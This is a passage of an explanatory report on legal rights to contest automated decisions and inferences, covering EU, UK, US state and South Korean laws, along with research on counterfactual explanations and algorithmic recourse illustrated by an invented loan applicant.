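The advance justification would require companies to explain methods they now keep secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this protection covers inferences about customers as well as the algorithms that produce them. While the directive was in draft, the EU's data protection supervisor asked for a guarantee that people could still see and correct their data. Legislators moved the point to the directive's introductory text.

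The lender could provide much of the justification without revealing a valuable secret. At a minimum, it would have to state what it wanted to infer, whether it relied on proxies for sensitive traits, and which of its data had a counterintuitive connection to the result. It could do this without publishing its model's weights. Detailed test results would be more useful to competitors, so the lender would probably want to show them only to a regulator. The Court of Justice has since accepted a similar arrangement for explanations of credit scores.

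Free expression is a more fundamental objection, at least in the United States. Technology Liberation Front argued that regulating inferences could conflict with the First Amendment, drawing on legal scholar Eugene Volokh's description of information privacy as a right to stop other people from speaking about you. An inference is a conclusion that one person reaches about another. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a related moral principle, that a person who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it.

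The objection would be strongest against a law that banned people from drawing or publishing conclusions, and is weaker against a duty to justify an inference before using it to refuse loans. American law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusals and regulates how credit bureaus prepare their reports. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that their right would have to be balanced against free expression and the freedom to run a business. Partly for this reason, a successful challenge under their proposal would not force a company to change its forecast. The conflict with free expression is harder to avoid for inferences that invade privacy without affecting any decision, such as Target's.

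### Rival proposals

Some scholars think that existing law already contains much of what is needed. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, argue that the GDPR's duty of accuracy covers opinions too. A shorter version of the argument, IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions*, describes an opinion as the result of applying an interpretative framework to facts to produce new, probable facts. Both the facts and the framework can be more or less accurate. In the loan case, the fact is that the applicant moved twice, and the framework includes a rule that deducts half a point for each move. She could dispute the rule while accepting that she moved twice.

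This route has the advantage of not needing new legislation. But the Court of Justice has so far used the right to rectification mainly to correct inputs, and Wachter and Mittelstadt read the GDPR's accuracy principle as limited to inputs too. An accuracy rule also couldn't have helped the teenager in the Target story, because the inference about her was accurate. The best argument for a new right is therefore that it would cover accurate inferences that nobody should have drawn.

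In *The Prediction Society*, Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue that the law should treat predictions separately from other inferences. They point out that predictions are difficult to verify and that acting on one can help make it come true. For example, someone refused by lenders because of a low score may have to borrow at a much higher interest rate, and may default because of that rate. A reliability test could then count her default as evidence that the score was right. The 2019 proposal distinguishes forecasts from checkable inferences, but its reliability requirement would not detect this problem unless the lender had to study the effects of its own refusals.

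Other critics doubt that individual rights can solve the problem at all. *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* argues that such rights give people little real control and were never designed to control the use of data as a whole, and it recommends structural measures instead. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, points out that people can't predict what a model will learn from seemingly harmless data, so they can't know what to protect. She wants the law to consider the relationship between organisations that collect data and those that draw inferences from it. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* proposes regulating what models are able to infer, partly through enforceable impact assessments.

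These criticisms apply mainly to the second half of the 2019 proposal. The first half is already a structural measure, since the lender would have to justify its formula even if no applicant complained. It is probably also the more valuable half, but only if a regulator reads the justifications. Otherwise, checking them would be left to applicants, most of whom lack the time and statistical knowledge to dispute them.

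Holder disagrees with these critics and argues that people should have the most control available over inferences about them. This might make sense for a shop's guess that a customer is pregnant, but it makes less sense for a credit score, because applicants could delete every unfavourable forecast and leave lenders with only the favourable ones.

### What has changed since 2019?

The clearest progress concerns sensitive traits. The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing traits such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but lawyers disagreed about when this covered data that reveal them only indirectly. One view was that it depended on the organisation's intent, so a pizzeria that delivered to a drug treatment centre would not be handling health data unless it meant to infer something about its customers' health. Another view was that the data had to be a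 reliable guide to the trait. Wachter and Mittelstadt rejected both conditions, because an unintended or mistaken inference can also affect how someone is treated.

The Court of Justice has since moved closer to their position. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online, and they could name a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that the extra protection for sensitive data also covers data from which a sensitive trait can be deduced. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that this protection applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

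This does not help the loan applicant, since a credit score is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. The extra protection also works mostly by requiring explicit consent or another special justification for using the data. It doesn't require anyone to show that the inference is sound.

The litigation against Austria's postal service has similar limits. Austrian Post used an algorithm to estimate people's political party preferences from social and demographic characteristics, so that it could sell addresses for targeted advertising. One man discovered that it had labelled him as having a strong affinity with a particular party. He had not consented and was upset by the label, although Austrian Post had not passed it on. In 2021 Austria's Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the processing. He also sought 1,000 euros in compensation, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that a claimant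 must show damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, though the damage doesn't have to reach any particular level of seriousness.

He could therefore stop Austrian Post from using the inference without proving which party he preferred. But he won because the inference was sensitive. He could not have made the same argument if Austrian Post had estimated his chance of repaying a loan.

In another 2023 ruling against Austrian Post, the Court of Justice closed a smaller gap by holding that people who ask are generally entitled to know the actual recipients of their data. Wachter and Mittelstadt had complained that companies were allowed to disclose only the categories of recipients, which made it hard to track down copies of an inference.

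California's privacy law lists inferences used to build a consumer profile as personal information, but Holder warned that its wording limited some rights to information that a business had collected from the consumer. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General concluded that consumers' right to know covers inferences that a business has generated itself, even from public sources. To withhold an inference as a trade secret, a business must show that it is one. The opinion carries weight with courts but does not bind them, and it left the right to deletion limited to information collected from the consumer. A Californian can therefore find out that a shop has marked her as probably pregnant, but she has no clear right to make it delete the label. The law also largely exempts information that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, so it adds little for someone disputing a credit bureau's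 score.

Germany's new rules on scoring and consumer loans resemble parts of the proposal. Their test of statistical relevance is similar to the reliability requirement, and their list of banned data specifies in advance what is not an acceptable basis for an inference. But the rules do not cover inferences in general, and they do not expressly let a borrower challenge a score as unreasonable.

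## Which laws let a person contest a result as well as its data?

No legislature has enacted a general right to reasonable inferences, but several laws let people contest an automated result as well as the data behind it. Some only entitle a person to an explanation. Others let the person have the case run again on corrected data, add evidence, or ask a human reviewer to reverse the decision, though few of these laws specify when the result has to change.

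Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify legal procedures for contesting a result by two features. The first is how precisely the law sets out the procedure, from fixed steps and deadlines to a bare duty to let people object. The second is whether the law also gives a substantive right, meaning a ground on which the person is entitled to win. American law on credit card billing is precise and substantive because it sets deadlines and lists the errors that count, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is neither precise nor substantive.

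| Law | Applies from | Learn the reason | Rerun on corrected data | Add evidence | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22(3) | May 2018 | Yes, through Article 15 | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 | Information about the decision | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
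| Minnesota: Consumer Data Privacy Act | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| South Korea: Credit Information Act | August 2020 | Main criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| California: privacy regulations | January 2027 | How the system used her data | No | Yes, in an appeal | Yes, unless the company offers an opt-out or an exception applies |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027 | Yes | Yes, in the August draft rules | Yes | If commercially reasonable |

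### New calculations in Minnesota and South Korea

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act has applied since 31 July 2025. When a company profiles someone to make an important decision about her, she has a right to question the result, see the data used and learn why the profiling led to the decision. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different decision, and what she could do to get one in future. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, she can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

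The Act doesn't specify what a company must do when someone questions a result drawn from accurate data. The company has to give its reason, but it doesn't have to appoint a reviewer or consider new evidence. The company's advice on how to get a different decision would amount to recourse, and the transferred employee might learn only that she should have moved less. She probably couldn't use the Act against a lender, since it exempts banks, credit unions and much of the data covered by federal financial law. A tenant whose landlord profiles applicants is more likely to be able to use it.

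Since August 2020, Article 36-2 of South Korea's Credit Information Act has covered evaluations that a credit bureau or financial company makes by computer, with no employee involved. The person evaluated can ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the data, and can submit information that she thinks would improve the result. If the data is inaccurate or out of date, she can demand a correction and a recalculation, although the company may refuse in some cases, such as when another law prevents it from complying.

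The right to a recalculation fills a gap in American credit law, which requires a bureau to delete a false record but doesn't require any lender to reconsider the application. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, Minnesota and South Korea give people a substantive right over the data, but only a procedure for disputing the result. Correcting the data may not change the decision, for example if only one of the invented applicant's two recorded moves belonged to a namesake.

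### A second look in Europe and Britain

Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a company uses only software to make an important decision about a person, either because a contract requires it or because the person has explicitly consented. The company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

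The Article does not set a deadline or specify who should conduct the review, what evidence counts or when the reviewer must change the result. If a bank employee reads the letter from the applicant's employer and confirms the refusal, the bank has arguably done everything Article 22(3) expressly requires. Any right the applicant has to a reversal would have to come from another rule.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording other parts of Article 22. The change would let a company rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a person could have made the same decision, which would probably make fully automated refusals easier to justify. The proposal keeps the three safeguards but does not define what it means to contest a decision.

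The United Kingdom rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, companies have been able to make important decisions by software alone on most ordinary legal grounds, with stricter conditions if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Parliament listed contesting separately from human intervention, so contesting presumably means more than having an employee look at the case. But the Act doesn't define it or specify when a challenge should succeed.

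### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but no right to a review, although it appears in a section on remedies. A person can ask the organisation that made an important decision about her to explain the main elements of the decision and what role a high-risk AI system played in it. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same explanation.

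It is also uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which organisations using such systems must assess their effects on fundamental rights. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define a high-risk system are in that chapter, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, and that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027.

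### An opt-out or an appeal in California

California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or let them appeal it afterwards to a human reviewer with authority to overturn it. The business must consider what the person submits in an appeal, but the rules set no test for when the reviewer must reverse the decision.

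A business doesn't have to offer either option, for example, if it uses software only to assess whether applicants can do a job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many lenders' decisions also fall outside the rules, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law regulates.

Another Californian law, SB 947, deals more directly with conclusions about workers. Signed on 30 September 2026, it requires managers to support any AI-driven dismissal or disciplinary measure with other evidence, such as performance reviews, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). The requirement applies whether or not the worker complains. It doesn't require the software's conclusion to be right, and an employer with a few critical reviews on file might satisfy it easily. But an employer could not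 lawfully dismiss someone on a low score alone, which is a stronger protection than a right to have the decision reviewed.

### Colorado's review

Colorado has the most detailed procedure of the American states discussed here. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and education. After a bad outcome, a person can have inaccurate data corrected. They can also have a human review and reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

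The Act expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. A person can therefore contest a decision based on a score but can't require the company to change the score.

The Act also requires that the reviewer be trained, have authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not default to the system's output. None of the other laws expressly forbids a reviewer to defer to the software, but the prohibition does not specify how strong the evidence must be before she reverses a decision.

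The state's Department of Law had to write rules to fill in the details. Its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), treated data and results very differently. If a company had not obtained a piece of data from the person and had no documents to support it, her word would be enough to establish that it was wrong. The company would then have to repeat the decision process with the correct data. This gives people a definite standard for winning a challenge to data, and it would help the applicant whose file contains a namesake's moves.

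For results, the draft told the reviewer to work out what kind of review could change the outcome. If the system might have malfunctioned, she should check it and run the case again. If it had lacked important information, or the case was atypical, she should consider the person's evidence. The draft gave three examples:

| Who asks for a review | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| A tenant whose file lists breaches of the rental agreement but omits that the landlord cleared her of some | The tenant's evidence that she was not at fault |
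| A tenant with a clean record and accurate data whom the system nevertheless expects not to pay rent | Whether the system malfunctioned; if the landlord can't fix it, the tenant's evidence, considered afresh |
| A shopper refused a store credit card because her credit score is below the threshold | Only whether the system worked as expected; it did, so the refusal stands |

The tenant in the second example has no false record to point to, but an implausible conclusion is enough to start an investigation. That investigation is meant to find a malfunction, and the draft does not explain what should happen if the system worked as designed and still reached a poor conclusion about the tenant. The store card example suggests that the refusal would stand. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, because a reviewer who stops once she knows the software worked has arguably defaulted to its output.

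In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for a less demanding review on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw objected that a revised draft of 6 October went beyond the statute, describing the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the power to override. That description omits the Act's requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. Crenshaw also opposed giving people their final scores, because they might use them to work out how a model operates. One person's score reveals very little about a model, but the worry is more reasonable if somebody can collect many scores and the data behind them.

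SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, focused on cost. The August draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the outcome severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. SIFMA asked the Department to limit such needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending. Where the presumption did not apply, the draft let a company weigh the harm to the person against factors such as its own size and the cost of the review, but still required it to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

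Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, went further by asking that companies distinguish the factors that produced a score from their reasons for acting on it, and that the rules separate correcting data from questioning a company's reliance on an inference. In the loan case, the lender would have to explain both how it arrived at a chance of 0.35 and why that chance justified a refusal.

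The Department has since adopted the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they expressly cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company can decline a request for human review. Other details may differ from the August draft.

### When an employee approves the result

A company might try to avoid these laws by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The GDPR's right to contest applies only to decisions made by software alone, although the 2023 SCHUFA ruling extended it to scores that lenders rely on heavily. In Britain, a decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

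California uses a stricter test of human involvement. The employee must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules do not require a business that meets this test to offer an appeal, presumably because a person has already judged the case. But that person judges it before the applicant knows what counted against her, so she has no chance to explain it.

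Colorado's Act covers more decisions. It applies whenever the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, even if an employee makes the final decision. The October draft went further and presumed that the output had this influence if the reviewer had seen an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful employee may reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but under the draft companies could rebut the presumption by showing that the employee had independently reviewed substantial information. It makes sense to ask companies for this evidence, since only they are likely to have records of the review.

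### The transferred employee in South Korea and Colorado

Suppose first that the transferred employee applies to a South Korean lender that uses the invented formula and no human judgement.

She could learn her result and the main criteria, and submit her employer's letter as favourable information. But she could not demand a recalculation, because her data is accurate and up to date. A recalculation wouldn't help her either, since the formula doesn't account for the reasons for moves. The right to submit favourable information works best when the model already uses that kind of information. Korean credit bureaus, for example, accept records of phone bills paid on time.

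The Korean right would help her if a fact about her had changed. For example, if she had paid off her card debt but the lender still used the old figure, she could demand a recalculation with the new one, and the result would be just good enough for approval.

In Colorado she could have a person review the letter. The Act would probably cover her application even though California's rules might not, because the Act applies to various sets of data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Under the August draft, she could also ask for everything the lender used, including the 0.35. She would find it all correct, and the Act would not let her have the score corrected.

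She could then request a human review and attach the letter. The lender might compare her to the shopper who wanted a store card, because its formula had worked and her score was below the threshold. She would have a good answer, because the shopper offered no new evidence, while her letter contains a fact that the formula didn't use. The draft recommends looking at the evidence in such cases.

If the reviewer decided that the transfers carried no extra risk, she could put the chance at about 0.60 and approve the loan. She could also conclude that the letter explained the moves without showing that the applicant was more likely to repay. The Act permits either conclusion if she has considered the evidence properly. Under the August draft, she would have 45 days to respond and would have to give reasons specific to that evidence.

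If the lender ignored the letter, the applicant could not sue under the Act. She would have to complain to the attorney general, who alone can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for the Act's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

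## How do counterfactual explanations and recourse methods work?

Minnesota's duty to tell people how to get a different decision and the Court of Justice's suggestion for explaining credit scores both require working out which inputs would change the outcome. Researchers have developed several methods that search for inputs that would lead to approval, but they differ in which inputs they allow and what they assume will happen when someone acts on the result.

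### The nearest input that brings approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method that became standard. In their example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan. To find such a statement, a computer looks for an altered input x′ that gives the wanted output y′ and stays as close as possible to the person's real input x. These aims conflict, because the closest input of all is her own file, which led to the refusal. The method therefore adds up a penalty for each and looks for the smallest total:

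λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, so the first part grows as that output gets further from the target. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The number λ sets how much weight the first part gets relative to the second. The computer solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again, repeating until the output is close enough to the target.

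Measuring distance means comparing, say, 1,000 euros of income with one house move. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature (each type of input, such as income) by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. To get the MAD of income, take the median income in the data, work out how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those gaps. The distance is the sum over all features k:

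d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

A large change in a feature therefore gets little weight if that feature varies a lot from person to person. Because the MAD uses medians, a few millionaires in the data barely affect it.

Suppose the MADs in the invented lender's data are 12,000 euros of income, 0.2 of the credit limit and one move. The applicant's chance is 0.35 and the target is 0.5, which requires z = 0. Changing her income by one unit of distance adds 0.6 to z, compared with 0.5 for moves and 0.3 for card use, so the search changes only her income. With λ = 100, it stops at an income of about 49,300 euros and a chance of 0.47. With λ = 1,000, it stops at about 51,700 euros. As λ rises further, the income approaches 52,000 euros, which is exactly one unit away. Paying off her card debt or having no recent moves would also bring approval, but each is two units away.

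The distance measure strongly affects which counterfactual is nearest. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding them up, the nearest counterfactual would have an income about 6,200 euros higher, card use about five percentage points lower and 0.43 fewer moves. Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to alter only one or two features, which makes the explanation much easier to understand.

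Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an unscaled squared distance, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The MAD distance didn't change earlier grades. But for a Black student with an exam score of 28.0, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction was a white student with a score of 33.5. This result exposes a serious problem with the model, but the student can't act on it.

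### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, looked for the easiest action that would get a person past the threshold, instead of the nearest input that would. Someone first specifies how each feature can change. For example, a person cannot change her age, can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can cancel only a whole number of credit cards. The computer then searches only the actions that these rules permit.

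Their method works for linear models, which add up weighted features, as the invented lender's model does. It gives each feature a limited set of possible values, then uses a solver to either find the easiest permitted action or prove that none would work. The 2017 method can't prove this, because its search may have missed a solution.

The invented applicant can't undo her past moves, though they will eventually stop counting as recent. Meanwhile, she can raise her income, pay off her card, or go halfway on both by earning 46,000 euros and using 20% of her credit limit. Ustun and colleagues call a list of such alternatives a flipset, and suggest that American lenders include one in the notice they send after a refusal.

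Some recourse methods measure the difficulty of an action in percentiles. If the easiest action has a difficulty of 0.25, the person has to shift at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for example by raising their income from the median to the 75th percentile.

Ordinary choices in building a model can unintentionally make recourse harder. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted, which nobody can change. The researchers point out that a developer could replace it with a feature for recent defaults.

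In another dataset, the median young adult had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles to get approval from a model trained without anyone under 35, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

### When one change causes another

So far, the calculations have assumed that the invented applicant can raise her income without changing anything else. Suppose the better-paid job is in another city. She takes it, earns 52,000 euros and moves for a third time. Now z = −1 + 2.6 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives her a chance of 0.38, and the lender refuses her again. With three recent moves, she would need to earn 62,000 euros.

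Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with this problem by modelling how features affect one another. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 only gets to $200,000. If each feature could change alone, she would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The method works out the effect of a raise in three steps:

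1. Find what is particular to this applicant. Thirty percent of her salary is $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than the savings rule predicts.
2. Set her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes $25,500 plus her extra $2,500, or $28,000.

Her new total is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, and the simple counterfactual asked for $25,000.

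Ignoring causes made the advice too demanding in that example and too optimistic in the invented one. The invented case is also harder to model because the third move results from taking the job, not from earning more. Karimi and colleagues mention that finding a better-paid job can change several features at once, but they left such actions for later work.

They also tried their method on German credit records, using gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. Under the counterfactual approach, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait until he was 38. When the researchers modelled causes, he only had to wait a year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan. Across 50 refused applicants, the counterfactual actions required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones under one type of model and 65% more under another. These differences depend on the causal model the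 researchers assumed and on how they weighed a year of waiting against a smaller loan.

A wrong causal model can produce bad advice too. The 2022 survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. Someone who knows which features affect which, but not by how much, can at best find actions that will probably work. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. Another reason was that they wanted people to use counterfactuals to check their records, and a clerical error in one record usually doesn't affect the others.

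A lender can't know where an applicant will find her next job, but it could tell her that a salary of 52,000 euros will qualify her for the loan only if she has no more than two recent moves. Ustun and colleagues suggest a similar warning, a list of other features that must not change. Such a warning would take the lender very little effort, and it would have saved the applicant from moving to another city for a loan she still couldn't get.

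### People whom no action can help

Under the invented formula, a high enough income can offset any other factor. Someone who had used her whole credit limit and moved four times would need an income of 90,000 euros. She has recourse in theory, though it may be useless to her. In models whose features have upper limits or only a few possible values, some people have no recourse even in theory.

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. For each person, they worked out every combination of features she could reach and ran the model on each one. If the model refused them all, no action could help her. They used three public credit datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, which has the same form as the invented formula, and XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table shows the share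 of refused people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit lines) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| GiveMeCredit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures account only for limits that apply to everyone, such as being unable to get younger. Individuals face further limits, so the real shares are probably higher.

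On HELOC, the XGBoost and random forest models were about equally accurate, so a lender could leave fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost. But the lender would have to check the particular model it had trained. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, got the same HELOC figures for the other two model types but 53.1% for XGBoost.

A lender may be right to refuse a person without recourse, because she may be a bad risk. But if she is a good risk, she can't show it by repaying a loan, because she won't get one.

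Some recourse tools give people false hope by suggesting changes they cannot make. On the HELOC dataset, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, suggested impossible actions to 42.1% of the people whom the XGBoost model refused. Ustun and colleagues' tool did the same for 41.1% of those whom the logistic regression refused. Both tools can check limits on single features but miss links between them. For example, they might suggest a longer account history to someone without allowing for her also getting older.

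### Reasons that can't change the result

Cheon and colleagues also tested whether reasons chosen with attribution methods such as SHAP help people get approved. They gave each feature a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. If the score is zero, changing that feature won't help unless the person also changes something else.

They then produced lists of up to four reasons, the number American lenders commonly give. For the logistic regression on HELOC, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained only features with a score of zero. For LIME, another attribution method, the figure was 92.7%.

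The attribution methods were only part of the problem, because only 41.0% of the refused people could get approval by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two together, and the remaining 22.2% had no recourse. SHAP named a helpful feature for 22.7% of refused people, so it missed nearly half of those who could get approval with a single change. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's rate only to 29.7%.

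Telling applicants which feature to change can mislead them if the lender doesn't also say how to change it. In an XGBoost model trained on the GiveMeCredit dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. Another, who was using 99% of her available credit, would have been approved if she had cut this to 66%, but not if she had cut it to 55%. Few lenders would want to defend such rules to a customer, though the rules may not prove that a particular refusal was wrong.

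Cheon and colleagues propose listing only features with a score above zero. If someone has no such features because no action can help her, they propose withholding the list and alerting the developers or a regulator.

That would help someone planning her next application, but it could hide errors in her file. A person can't change her age, so the lender would never list age, even if it had recorded the wrong date of birth. The applicant with a namesake would have a similar problem if the lender treated past moves as unchangeable.

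### Getting accepted or becoming a better risk

An action can get a loan applicant approved without making them any more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's output, from improvement, a change in the true outcome. In its example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may hide her symptoms and get in, but she is just as infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk.

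Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a, given her current features) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the true outcome is good, for example that she repays, and γ is the probability she wants to reach. Other recourse methods put the model's output in place of Y. This method considers only features that affect the true outcome, so it would never produce the advice to take cough drops.

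With a full causal model, the researchers can estimate this probability for one person. If they know only which features affect which, they use the average effect among people who resemble that person in the features the action does not affect. In simulations where the causal knowledge was correct, the method led to both improvement and acceptance.

In the loan case, a higher salary gives the applicant more money to repay with. She could also clear her card with a loan from her brother, which would bring her score to 0.5 but leave her owing as much as before. König and colleagues argue that an organisation can't sensibly guarantee approval for actions like this, because it would be committing itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. Without a guarantee, she might borrow from her brother and find that the lender had since changed its model.

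### Advice that stops working

Lenders retrain their models as new data comes in, and earlier studies found that even retraining on the same data can invalidate recourse. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) showed in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that recourse can also become invalid because people follow the advice. They call recourse performatively valid if people whom the old model would accept after following the advice are still accepted once the model has learned from their data.

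In their main example, an employer screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model gives credit for a master's degree and for frequent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program, but anyone can run a tool that generates GitHub activity every day. If many rejected applicants do this, the activity no longer indicates skill. The retrained model then ignores it, and the applicants still don't get an interview even though they followed the advice.

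The same could happen at the invented lender. Suppose applicants use 40% of their credit limit on average, and many applicants the lender refuses clear their cards with family loans. Card use might then stop predicting repayment. The retrained formula could drop card use and subtract its old average effect, 0.6, from everyone's total. An applicant who had cleared her card to reach z = 0 would now get −1.6 + 2 − 1 = −0.6, the same score she had before clearing it.

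Advice to make a real improvement can also fail. In another of the researchers' examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the employer accepts all of them. The applicants it rejects have no degree and tend to be worse at working independently, which the employer can't observe directly. If they all get degrees, only about 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed the advice.

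König and colleagues also ran simulations based on real college data, with a model that predicts first-year grades. Among students who followed counterfactual or causal recourse, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% after retraining. It did not change for those who followed improvement-focused recourse. The experiment shows how badly advice can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvements. They nevertheless advise organisations to recommend only actions that can make people better qualified. This is sensible advice, although applicants may find those actions harder and more expensive.

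### What recourse takes for granted

All these methods treat the refusal as correct. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse changes both the applicant's true state and the decision. She becomes someone who will repay, and the lender then approves her.

Recourse can require changes from people who were good credit risks from the start. When Ustun and colleagues left people under 35 out of the training data, recourse became harder for young adults, whether or not they later got into financial difficulty. Some young adults would have had to make large changes to overcome a mistake in the model.

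Huang and Grote add that people usually need different counterfactuals for recourse and for contestation. To plan ahead, a person needs to know about features she can change. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know whether a different race, sex or age would have changed the result. Huang and Grote also note that an organisation can use recourse to steer people's choices about education and money, which some would consider paternalistic.

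Improvement-focused recourse has the same limitation. It could tell the transferred employee which actions would make her more likely to repay, but it would estimate her chance of repaying from the lender's data, which doesn't distinguish job transfers from other moves. If her transfers carry no extra risk, her real chance is already about 0.60. If she followed the advice and found a job in her own city that pays 52,000 euros, the lender would put her chance at 0.50 and approve the loan, although her real chance would have risen to about 0.73.

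## What evidence shows that a prediction about one person is wrong?

Recourse methods help a refused applicant get a different answer next time. To contest the refusal itself, she needs evidence that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanation methods don't supply enough of this evidence. They say stronger evidence comes from incorrect inputs, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never considered.

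### Two ways to be wrong

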